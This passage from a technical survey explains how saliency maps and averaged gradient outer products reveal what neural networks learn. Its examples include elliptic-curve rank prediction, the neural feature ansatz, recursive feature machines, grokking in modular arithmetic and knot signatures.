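Always answering "rank 1" would be right about half the time. Using more primes lowered accuracy in all three ranges, and this held with other random seeds. The extra features may make overfitting easier, since the number of curves stayed about the same. Bieri and colleagues also mention earlier work in which Mestre–Nagao sums sometimes predicted ranks better with a smaller bound, which the earlier researchers attributed to murmurations.

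Accuracy fell sharply for a few epochs in two of the four training runs and then recovered. The researchers attribute the drops to occasional large steps by the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. Without a plot of accuracy beside it, readers could easily mistake a map from one of those epochs for a stage of learning.

### From waves to small primes

In the earliest epochs, a network predicts the same rank for every curve, and the starting weights determine which rank. Once it starts to separate the curves, the average saliency for ranks 0 and 1 oscillates along the primes like murmurations. The oscillation appears in all four ranges if the primes go up to the conductor.

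For conductors below 10,000, the oscillation then fades. The rank-0 map flattens and gives more weight to small primes, much as the Mestre–Nagao sum does, and a rank-2 map appears with a similar shape and the opposite sign. But for conductors from 300,000 to 310,000, the oscillation in the rank-1 map remains prominent through all 100 plotted epochs.

Murmurations distinguish odd ranks from even ones, so they help little in telling rank 0 from rank 2, which the small primes separate well. Only 5% of the curves in the lowest range have rank 2, so a network gains far more at first from separating ranks 0 and 1. This may be why the wave comes first.

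The choice of primes also determines whether a wave can appear. In the table of averages, for conductors around 300, the even-rank values first change sign near $p = 30$ and the odd-rank values near $p = 45$. If the wave stretches in proportion to the conductor, the first sign changes for conductors around 300,000 would occur at primes of roughly 30,000 to 45,000. Primes below 10,000 would then cover less than the first half-wave. This fits the finding that, when the network receives only those primes, the pattern is visible only for conductors up to 10,000.

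It is less clear why the oscillation lasts in the highest range. It may be more useful there. Or the network for that range may be at an earlier stage of learning after the same number of epochs, since it has 22 times as many features as the network for the lowest range, about the same number of curves to learn from, and the lowest accuracy of all. Comparing the networks at equal accuracy instead of equal epochs would help separate the two explanations.

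Pozdnyakov (2024), in *Predicting root numbers with neural networks*, found a similar overall picture by examining the filters of convolutional networks. Both weightings appeared, with the Mestre–Nagao one dominant for L-functions of the type that elliptic curves have. The murmuration weighting mattered more for predicting the root number, which is expected to be 1 for even ranks and −1 for odd ones. His networks received averages over blocks of neighbouring primes. According to Bieri and colleagues, this averaging amplifies murmurations, so they used individual primes.

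### Why the first maps show class averages

The early waves follow from how training starts. Consider a linear classifier, which computes the score for rank $v$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

$$S_v(\mathbf{x}) = c_v + \sum_p w_p^v\,x_p$$

Its saliency map is the list of weights. Suppose all the weights start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the average classification loss, with learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ curves, changes them by

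$$\Delta \mathbf{w}^v = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_E \mathbf{x}_E\,\big(\mathbf{1}[E \in v] - P_v\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_E$ holds the features of curve $E$, the bold 1 equals 1 if the curve has rank $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_v$ is the probability that the network gives to that rank. Curves of rank $v$ thus add a multiple of their features to the weights, and all other curves subtract one. If $P_v$ equals the true share $\pi_v$ of that rank in the data, the sum simplifies to

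$$\Delta \mathbf{w}^v = \eta\,\pi_v\,(\mathbf{m}_v - \mathbf{m})$$

where $\mathbf{m}_v$ is the average of the features over rank $v$ and $\mathbf{m}$ is the average over all curves. If the probability does not match the share, there is an extra term proportional to $\mathbf{m}$.

If two equally common classes have average features (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), the overall average is (0, 0) and each class's share is 0.5. The first step for the first class is then 0.5 × (0.2, 0) = (0.10, 0) per unit of learning rate, and for the second class it is (−0.10, 0). The second feature has the same average in both classes, so it gets no weight.

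For curves of ranks 0 and 1, the difference between the class averages at each prime is

$$\mu_p = \operatorname{avg}\{\tilde a_p : \text{rank } 1\} - \operatorname{avg}\{\tilde a_p : \text{rank } 0\}$$

This is the murmuration curve, so the early map for rank 1 should follow $\mu_p$, and the map for rank 0 should follow the same curve upside down.

The derivation assumes a linear score and plain gradient descent. But the actual networks have several layers, and Bieri and colleagues trained them with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The evidence that the result carries over to these networks is a direct comparison. For conductors from 100,000 to 110,000, they smoothed the early rank-1 map over 25 neighbouring primes, scaled the curves to the same size, and plotted the map on top of $\mu_p$. They judged the match by eye and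 describe it as clear enough that someone could have predicted murmurations from the map.

If the explanation is right, the early map contains little beyond the class averages, which one line of code can compute without a neural network. This also makes the map fairly trustworthy, since the averages are a property of the curves regardless of what the network does later. Plotting the class averages first is a good habit in any such study, because it shows how much of an early map they already explain.

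### How linear the networks are

A gradient map can serve as a scoring formula only if the network is close to linear. Bieri and colleagues tested this on 1,000 fixed test curves at every epoch. They measured how much of the predicted rank's score is left over after subtracting the score at zero and the total of input times gradient:

$$R_v(\mathbf{x}) = S_v(\mathbf{x}) - S_v(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_p w_p^v(\mathbf{x})\,x_p$$

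In the first three epochs, the median leftover was at most 2.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest class scores. The linear formula gave the same rank as the network for every curve in the sample. The researchers conclude that the linear reading is very accurate at this stage.

The leftover is larger in relative terms when divided by the change in score from zero to the input, with a median between about 0.3 and 1.0 over all epochs and conductor ranges. Early in training, this ratio can be large even when the leftover is a small fraction of the gap between class scores. Suppose the class scores range from −1 to 1, mostly because of constants, and a curve's features move its score by only 0.1. A leftover of 0.04 is then 2% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores but 40% of the change. Agreement on the predicted rank is also easy while the network gives every curve the same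 answer. The match with the murmuration curve is therefore better support for the linear reading than the 2.4% figure.

As training continues, the approximation gets worse, and the error varies more from curve to curve. An average map then no longer gives the coefficients of a score. For example, the function

$$S(x) = 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

has a gradient of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and 4 at $x = 0.8$. The average gradient is 2, which is wrong at both points, and a linear score with a coefficient of 2 would respond to changes that the real function ignores.

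The late resemblance to the Mestre–Nagao weights therefore shows only that the network is, on average, more sensitive to small primes, and that its sensitivity declines at a similar rate as the primes grow. It doesn't show that the network computes the Mestre–Nagao sum. The comparison also uses absolute values, which hide any differences in sign between curves. Konda's analysis of a different network found the formula's weights in a single neuron, which is stronger evidence that networks can learn the sum. For later training in general, averaged products of gradients preserve information that an average map loses.

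### Regrouping the curves and testing random sequences

These maps group curves by predicted rank, so Bieri and colleagues recomputed the averages with the curves grouped by true rank. The comparison with $\mu_p$ uses the recomputed averages, so the early oscillation does not depend on grouping by prediction. They published the regrouped maps for the other epochs as plots but did not report a measure of how much the grouping matters.

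The control leaves one gap because the researchers still differentiated the score of the predicted rank. A curve's map can therefore jump when its prediction changes, even if the curve stays in the same group. This hardly matters late in training, when predicted and true ranks agree for more than 96% of curves, but it could matter a good deal in the early epochs. Using the score of the true rank throughout would remove the problem.

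In another check, which used no gradients, the researchers generated 500,000 artificial sequences by drawing each trace independently from the Sato–Tate distribution, which describes how the traces of a typical elliptic curve spread out. They fed the sequences to the network for conductors below 10,000, grouped them by predicted rank and averaged the traces in each group. The averages for ranks 0, 1 and 2 separated clearly, in a way that resembled the real data.

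Some separation was inevitable, because sorting random inputs by a score always recovers something of what the score depends on. For example, if two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or −1 at random and a classifier's score is just $x_1$, the inputs that score high average (1, 0) and those that score low average (−1, 0). Only the shape of the separation is therefore informative, since it shows the pattern that the network associates with each rank. That pattern is not new evidence about elliptic curves, because the artificial sequences contained no link between primes for the network to find.

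### What the network did not discover

Yidi Qi, a member of the same group, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale for a tutorial in Howard, Qi and Silva's *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026). The data were 17,340 curves of rank 0 or 1 with conductors up to 3,000, and the network had about 40,000 weights. It reached an accuracy of 99.88% in ten epochs. The maps at three checkpoints differed greatly:

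| Epoch | Average saliency map |
|---|---|
| 1 | Noise without visible structure |
| 4 | Smooth, oscillating below about 4,000, with opposite signs for the two ranks |
| 7 | Concentrated in the small primes, fading towards zero for large ones |

Epoch numbers are not comparable between the two studies. One epoch is about 27 training steps in the tutorial and ten in the study by Bieri and colleagues, and the networks and batch sizes also differ. In both studies, an oscillation comes before a concentration on small primes.

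The smoothness of these maps and their opposite signs come from the design of the network and are not evidence about elliptic curves. Qi attributes the smoothness to the filters, which are the same all along the prime sequence. An ordinary network with almost the same number of weights, and separate weights for each prime, was nearly as accurate, at 99.13%, but Qi notes that such networks do not produce smooth maps. One would also expect opposite signs from any classifier that chooses between two classes using such features.

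Qi also notes that the maps show only that the network gave weight to the region where the murmuration signal was already known to be strongest, not that it discovered murmurations. Someone had to know the wave already to recognize it. Historically, the averages and a simpler method came first, whereas in the knot study the saliency came before the theorem. The paper by He and colleagues goes further, warning that saliency maps and filters do pick up murmurations, but that the familiar Mestre–Nagao sums dominate the signal. A researcher who looked only at the finished network's map might well have concluded that the network had relearned an old formula and stopped there.

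### Tracking curvature and interactions

A gradient map at each checkpoint shows how strongly each feature acts but not whether it acts alone. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, track four numbers per feature during training:

- **Impact** is the average absolute gradient.
- **Volatility** is the variance of the gradient across inputs.
- **Non-linearity** is the average absolute second derivative, or how fast the gradient changes as the feature itself changes.
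- **Interaction** is the average absolute rate at which the gradient changes as another feature changes, added up over all the other features.

Take two features that are each 1 or −1 at random. The four numbers for $x_1$ depend on the function as follows:

| Function | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1^2$ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
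| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the last two functions, a signed average map would miss $x_1$ entirely. Impact adds little to existing methods, since on a housing dataset it correlated at 0.98 with ordinary gradient importance and at 0.96 with average absolute SHAP values. Volatility would be easy to add to the elliptic-curve study, because it needs only the gradients the researchers already have. It would show at which primes the average map describes individual curves poorly.

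Second derivatives are harder to obtain, because those of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. Najafi and colleagues temporarily replace each ReLU with a rounded version:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The second derivative at $z = 0$ is $\beta/4$, so a sharper corner gives a larger value. The bend also gets narrower, which partly offsets this in an average over many inputs. Still, the curvature belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network computes, and its size depends partly on the choice of $\beta$. The amount of computation also makes this difficult, since 26,800 features form about 359 million pairs to check for interactions.

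The group's clearest example uses artificial loan data in which one feature acts alone and two others matter only in combination. In a network that eventually explained 99% of the variation in the target, the impact of the first feature rose early. The interaction scores of the other two stayed near zero for about 60 epochs and then rose sharply, along with the network's performance. A smaller network never developed clear interaction scores and explained only 25% of the variation.

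The argument about class averages explains the delay. If the target is $x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, each feature has the same average when the target is 1 as when it is −1. If a linear model starts with zero weights, its first training step therefore leaves the weights of both features at zero. Najafi and colleagues conclude that networks consistently learn simple linear effects before interactions. Their artificial data support this for effects of that kind, but a strong interaction might well be learned before a weak linear effect, and the loan experiment doesn't test that.

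They also propose a rise in volatility as an early warning of overfitting. In their bicycle hire example, volatility rose around epoch 120, when performance on held-out data stopped improving, so the example does not show that the rise gives early warning.

Their most practical example concerns a shortcut in the Waterbirds dataset. Most of the pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. They divided the impact in the center of the picture by the impact around the edges and tracked this ratio during training. They also measured accuracy on the minority of pictures in which the background does not match the bird.

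| Epoch | Centre-to-edge ratio | Accuracy, held-out pictures | Accuracy, minority pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.154 | 57.2% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.702 | 68.1% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 0.403 | 65.6% | 29.9% |
| 15 | 0.388 | 64.3% | 29.9% |
| 20 | 0.356 | 64.9% | 30.2% |

Between epochs 5 and 9, the ratio nearly halved while accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, so the maps showed a change that accuracy alone would hardly reveal. The researchers interpret this as the network relying less on the bird and more on the background, and the low accuracy on minority pictures suggests such a shortcut. But that accuracy was lowest at epoch 1, when the ratio was highest, whereas the interpretation implies that the two should rise and fall together. The ratio also measures position rather than content, and birds are not always in the middle of the picture. Testing the network at every checkpoint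 on pictures of the same bird against both backgrounds would show directly when the background began to change the network's answer.

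## Averaged gradients and how networks learn features

Maps from successive checkpoints show which features a network comes to respond to, but not why training strengthens those features rather than others. One theory, based on the same input gradients that make up a saliency map, is that each layer gives more weight to the features that, averaged over the training data, most affect the network's output.

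### The average gradient outer product

The theory uses products of gradient values. For one input, the outer product of the gradient with itself is a square table with an entry for every pair of features, and each entry is the product of their two gradient values. Averaging these tables over $n$ inputs gives the average gradient outer product:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)^\top$$

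The diagonal entries of $G$ are the features' average squared saliency values. An off-diagonal entry is far from zero if the gradients for its two features tend to be large on the same inputs and their signs usually match or usually differ. If the network has several outputs, $G$ is the sum of the matrices for each output.

Take the function $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs:

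| Signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Gradient | First value squared | Second value squared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + and + | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + and − | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| − and + | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| − and − | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a direction $\mathbf{z}$ of length 1, $\mathbf{z}^\top G\,\mathbf{z}$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes in that direction. In this example, that average is 0.75 for raising both features together and 0.25 for raising one while lowering the other. The directions with the largest values are the top eigenvectors of $G$. *xRFM* (2025) compares learning features this way to a supervised form of principal component analysis.

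The off-diagonal entries of $G$ don't measure interactions in the sense used by Najafi and colleagues. Every entry of $G$ is 1 for $x_1 + x_2$, even though the features act separately. For $x_1 x_2$, the off-diagonal entries are 0 when each feature is 1 or −1 at random, even though each feature's effect depends entirely on the other.

### The neural feature ansatz

A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$, which has a row for each unit and a column for each input feature. The diagonal of $W^\top W$ adds up the squared weights attached to each feature, so it shows how strongly the layer picks that feature up. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that this matrix has the same shape as $G$ in every layer $\ell$ of a trained network:

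$$W_\ell^\top W_\ell \;\propto\; G_\ell^{\,\alpha}$$

Here $G_\ell$ uses gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. The proposal is called the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer that must be justified later. The original version had $\alpha = 1$, and later versions allow other powers, often 1/2. Raising $G$ to a power keeps its eigenvectors and changes only their relative strengths.

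For a network with one hidden unit, the ansatz is exact. If $f(\mathbf{x}) = a\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, where $\sigma$ is the unit's activation function, then

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{x}) = a\,\sigma'(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad G = a^2\,\operatorname{avg}\big[\sigma'(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2\big]\;\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top$$

The weight matrix has the single row $\mathbf{w}^\top$, so $W^\top W = \mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top$. With $\mathbf{w} = (3, 1)$, both matrices are multiples of

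$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This holds even for random weights, so training plays no part in it. With more hidden units, it does. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, write the general case as

$$G = W^\top K\,W$$

where $K$ is the average gradient outer product with respect to the numbers entering the hidden units' activation functions. With one unit, $K$ is just a number. With several, $K$ could distort the shape of $W^\top W$ unless the two matrices fit together.

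Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a target that summed products of neighbouring features and depended on only five of the inputs. After training, the correlation between $W^\top W$ and $G$ was 0.93. When they replaced $K$'s eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53. Much of the agreement therefore depends on how training aligns $K$ with the weights.

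### Evidence from trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiles and neckties in celebrity photographs. In four of these tasks, the correlation between $W^\top W$ and $G$ in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. Across 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlations were above 0.85. For these tasks, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted all starting weights before the comparison, so the correlations reflect what training added.

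*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (2024), the version published in *Science*, extends the evidence to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and language models. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, Mikhail Belkin, one of the mechanism's developers, claims only that it explains "at least some" of how networks select features.

One of the celebrity networks learned a shortcut. It detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonal of $G$ was brightest at the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eye region marked by $G$ reduced it by 27.2%. The researchers chose the eye region because the network was sensitive to it, so replacing a random region of the same size would have been a useful control, but the small effect of replacing the lips is still striking.

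These correlations show that the weights and the averaged gradients end up similar, but not that the gradients guide learning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore built a learner that uses $G$ explicitly.

### Recursive feature machines

Their recursive feature machine adds feature learning to a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K_M(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i), \qquad K_M(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z}) = e^{-\gamma\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z})^\top M\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z})}}$$

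The matrix $M$ sets how much each feature counts towards the distance between two inputs. If $M$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a difference of 1 in the first feature gives a distance of 1, and the same difference in the second gives only 0.1. An ordinary kernel machine never changes $M$. The recursive version updates it as follows:

1. Start with all features counting equally.
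2. Solve a system of linear equations for the coefficients $\alpha_i$ that fit the training data.
3. Compute $G$ for the fitted function.
4. Replace $M$ with $G$, or a power of it, and return to step 2.

The machine has no layers, so it needs no backpropagation. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives 1/2 as the usual power.

The first fit can be poor and still identify the right features. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves this for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. The first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but its $G$ already picks out those directions, which step 4 then amplifies.

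On the 121 tabular tasks, the recursive machine averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. So the kernel alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the lead over neural networks, and feature learning adds the remaining 1.6 percentage points. The machine took 40 minutes and the neural networks took five hours.

The stronger evidence for the theory is that the machine and the networks learn similar features. On 12 celebrity tasks, the top eigenvectors of $M$ and the network's first-layer $W^\top W$ had a correlation above 0.99. Researchers have since used the method to monitor and steer AI models, among other things, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026).

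### Sudden late generalization in modular arithmetic

Neural networks sometimes fit their training data perfectly but do badly on new data for a long time before suddenly improving, which researchers call grokking. The standard example is arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 40 + 30 is 9 modulo 61. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a recursive feature machine on this task. They encoded each of the two numbers as 61 features, with a 1 at the number's own position and zeros elsewhere.

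The machine solves its equations exactly, so its training error was zero at every iteration. For about eight iterations, its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and its test error hardly changed. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. Grokking therefore does not require a neural network or gradient descent.

The matrix $M$ had been changing all along. The part of $M$ that links the two numbers developed stripes, approaching what mathematicians call a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place:

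$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its distances from this form and from the final $M$ both shrank steadily while test accuracy was still flat. But neither measure could have predicted the jump, because the first requires knowing which pattern to look for and the second requires the finished model.

To test whether the stripes mattered, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices. A kernel machine without feature learning then solved the task. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs, but without the transformation they did not reach it in 3,000 epochs. The striped structure is therefore enough to solve the task, and the particular values in the stripes hardly matter.

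Neural networks trained on the original inputs developed the same stripes. The correlation between $W^\top W$ and the square root of $G$ was between 0.92 and 0.96 for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The evidence about how networks learn comes from two such different procedures arriving at the same structure. The recursive machine's success alone is not evidence, because the machine uses $G$ by design.

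Mallinar and colleagues also link the stripes to an algorithm for adding numbers modulo a prime by multiplying their Fourier transforms, which earlier researchers had found in neural networks. They prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out this algorithm. The proof assumes training on every possible pair and a separate matrix for each answer, so it doesn't fully explain the experiment. Kernel machines and neural networks may also differ when the data contain errors, since *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified kernel machine to close a gap between them on corrupted mathematical data.

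### Where the proportionality holds and fails

The right power $\alpha$ depends on the number of layers. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that $\alpha = 1/L$ for a network of $L$ layers without activation functions. For example, if each layer multiplies a single number by $w$, the output is $w^L x$ and $G = w^{2L}$, so the first layer's $W^\top W = w^2 = G^{1/L}$. The proof assumes training in infinitely small steps and starting weights that are balanced between neighbouring layers. Without that balance, the result still holds in the long run if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

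The proofs cover less for networks with activation functions. Beaglehole and colleagues show that at the start of training, the changes in the weights push both matrices in the same direction. Their proof applies to an infinitely wide network and random data with very many features. In their experiments, large starting weights weakened the match between the matrices. They also built a dataset that disrupts the match early in training.

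The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ is a counterexample. Tansley and colleagues note that a network with two hidden units and no biases can represent it only if each unit responds to a single feature. The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are then zero, but those of every positive power of $G$ are not. Now add a third unit with weights (1, 1) whose output the network ignores. The function stays the same, but

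$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 4G$$

The ansatz can therefore fail or hold for the same function, depending on weights that have no effect on any prediction.

An accurate network can also have a different $G$ from the true function. Suppose the true function is $x_2 + 0.01\cos(10{,}000\,x_1)$ and the network outputs $x_2$. The network's error never exceeds 0.01, but the average squared gradient with respect to $x_1$ is about 5,000 for the true function and zero for the network.

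### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz "an educated guess" and derive an alternative from the condition that training has settled. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the weights stop changing when

$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{u}_i\,\mathbf{h}_i^\top = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ with respect to $W\mathbf{h}_i$. Multiplying from the left by $W^\top$ turns $\mathbf{u}_i$ into the gradient with respect to the layer's input, by the chain rule. Rearranging gives the theorem:

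$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}_i\;\mathbf{h}_i^\top$$

This holds, for example, in a network with one weight, $f = wx$. The only training example is $x = 1$ with a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda = 0.25$. Training settles at $w = 0.8$, where the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is $(0.8 - 1) \times 0.8 = -0.16$. Multiplying by $x$ and dividing by $-\lambda$ gives 0.64, which is $w^2$.

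For the first layer, the diagonal of the right-hand side is the average of input times the gradient of the loss, divided by $-\lambda$. Once training has converged, the squared weights on a feature therefore equal this value exactly, whereas the ansatz relates them only approximately to average squared gradients.

The two formulas separate sharply on data that Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed for the purpose. The target was

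$$y = 0.02\,x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$$

and all but about one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so $G$ is concentrated on the first two features. But the network needs larger weights on the last two to get the rare inputs right. The similarity to $W^\top W$, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.994 for the theorem's formula and below 0.068 for $G$.

On ordinary tabular data, a recursive machine based on the theorem performed about as well as the version based on $G$, averaging 85.2% against 85.1%. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also show that, for a common type of kernel, the two updates differ only in how they measure similarity between training examples, which may explain why the ansatz usually works.

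The theorem requires weight decay and holds only once training has settled. For most of training, its formula correlates poorly with the weights, so it is little use for tracking features as they develop. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes another correction, which keeps the outer product but uses gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output.

### From averaged gradients to a single map

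In a network where the input enters only through the first layer, every saliency map is a mixture of that layer's weights:

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{x}) = W^\top \mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(\mathbf{x})$ lists how strongly the output responds to each hidden unit's input. If the network has one hidden unit, any map that isn't blank shows the learned weights up to scale. With more units, the map is a mixture of their weights that changes from input to input, as the table's gradients for $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ show.

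A non-zero value in a single map proves that the first layer passes the feature on, because a feature whose first-layer weights are all zero has zero saliency everywhere. The two formulas for $W^\top W$ don't make a zero in a single map stronger evidence that the network ignores the feature, because both concern sums over the whole training set.

An averaged saliency map can still miss what a network has learned. In modular addition, a striped matrix has the same value all along its diagonal, so a map of average squared saliency would be flat, and all the structure is in the off-diagonal entries. For multiplication, those entries look disordered until the numbers are reordered in a way that turns multiplication into addition.

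The elliptic-curve study left open whether the trained network computes something like a Mestre–Nagao sum, and the full matrix could help answer this. If a score depends on the input only through one weighted sum, its $G$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the weights up to scale and an overall sign. This holds however non-linear the score is, whereas the average saliency map could cancel to zero. Bieri and colleagues already have the gradients for 3,000 test curves. For the networks with 1,229 primes, the calculation would need one matrix of about 1.5 million entries per score.

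## From saliency to theorems in mathematics

In the elliptic-curve study, the maps recovered a pattern that mathematicians already knew. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) used saliency to look for new patterns, and in two cases this led to a proof. The team included DeepMind researchers and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney. A proof shows that the pattern holds for the mathematical objects, even if the map described the network badly.

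Their introductory example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. Suppose a network receives the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area of a convex solid, and must predict the number of faces. The answer is the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus 2, so a cube has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. A network that had learned this exactly would have the gradient (−1, 1, 0, 0) for every solid. The map would show that volume and area don't matter, and would give the coefficients for vertices and edges. When the relation isn't linear, a map can only suggest which inputs deserve study.

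### Predicting a knot's signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the loop or passing it through itself. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, which are quantities that such deformations leave unchanged. One algebraic invariant is the signature, which is always an even integer. Others are geometric. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, in which volumes and lengths have definite values.

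Davies and colleagues hypothesized that a hyperbolic knot's geometric invariants predict its signature. They chose the signature because it is easy to compute even for large knots and a network can treat each of its values as a class. They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It predicted the signatures of held-out knots correctly 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and when it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

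To find out which inputs mattered, the group averaged the absolute gradient of the loss $L$ over all the knots in a dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

As with probability gradients, confident correct predictions add very little to such an average, so the scores mainly describe knots for which the model also gives appreciable probability to other signatures.

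The scores also depend on the scale of the inputs. The group reports subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its variance, rather than by the more usual standard deviation, which gives all inputs the same spread. If it did divide by the variance, an input with a standard deviation of 2 has its gradient multiplied by 4 instead of 2, which moves it up the ranking. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence that one input matters more than another.

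The researchers trained the network ten times, with a new random seed and data split each time, to draw 95% error bars. Three inputs stood out: the "longitudinal translation" and the real and imaginary parts of the "meridional translation". A new network trained on these three alone was about as accurate as the original, so they contain almost everything the first network had extracted from the geometry.

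### The natural slope

All three numbers describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, that surrounds the knot like a tube. In the hyperbolic geometry this torus is flat, so it can be unrolled onto a plane. One curve on it, the meridian, circles the tube once, and another, the longitude, runs once along the knot. When the torus is unrolled, each curve becomes a step in the plane, which a complex number can describe. The meridian's step is $\mu = a + bi$ and the longitude's is $\lambda$, with the plane rotated so that $\lambda$ is a positive real number.

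The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \operatorname{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The slope has a geometric meaning. A straight path that leaves the meridian at a right angle eventually meets it again, after covering one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the slope. With $\mu = 1 + i$ and $\lambda = 8$, the slope is 4, and the path is 8 − 4(1 + i) = 4 − 4i, which is at right angles to 1 + i.

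The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. A linear model with the slope as its only input reached 78% accuracy, the same as the original network. This was a good reason to concentrate on the slope, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models are right about the same knots.

The saliency scores are not enough to derive the formula. At the knot in the example, the gradient of half the slope is 0 for $a$, −2 for $b$ and 0.25 for $\lambda$, even though setting $a$ to zero would lower the slope from 4 to 0. Averaging over many knots gives $a$ a nonzero score, because its gradient is not zero elsewhere, but the averages still don't show how $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ combine.

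Kolmogorov–Arnold networks rank the three quantities somewhat differently. These networks learn a curve for each connection instead of the single weight an ordinary network learns, so a user can see which inputs have large curves without computing a gradient map. One with only about 200 parameters predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy. It relied mostly on $a$, whereas the saliency scores had put $b$ first. Accuracy was 65.0% with $a$ alone and 43.8% with $b$ alone.

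The slope formula suggests a reason. The slope has the same sign as $a$, while $b$ appears only as a square and so can't be used to tell a positive signature from a negative one. But a small change in $b$ can have a larger effect than a small change in $a$, as it does at the knot in the example. The mathematicians needed only the selection of quantities, and both methods selected the same three.

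### A failed conjecture and a theorem

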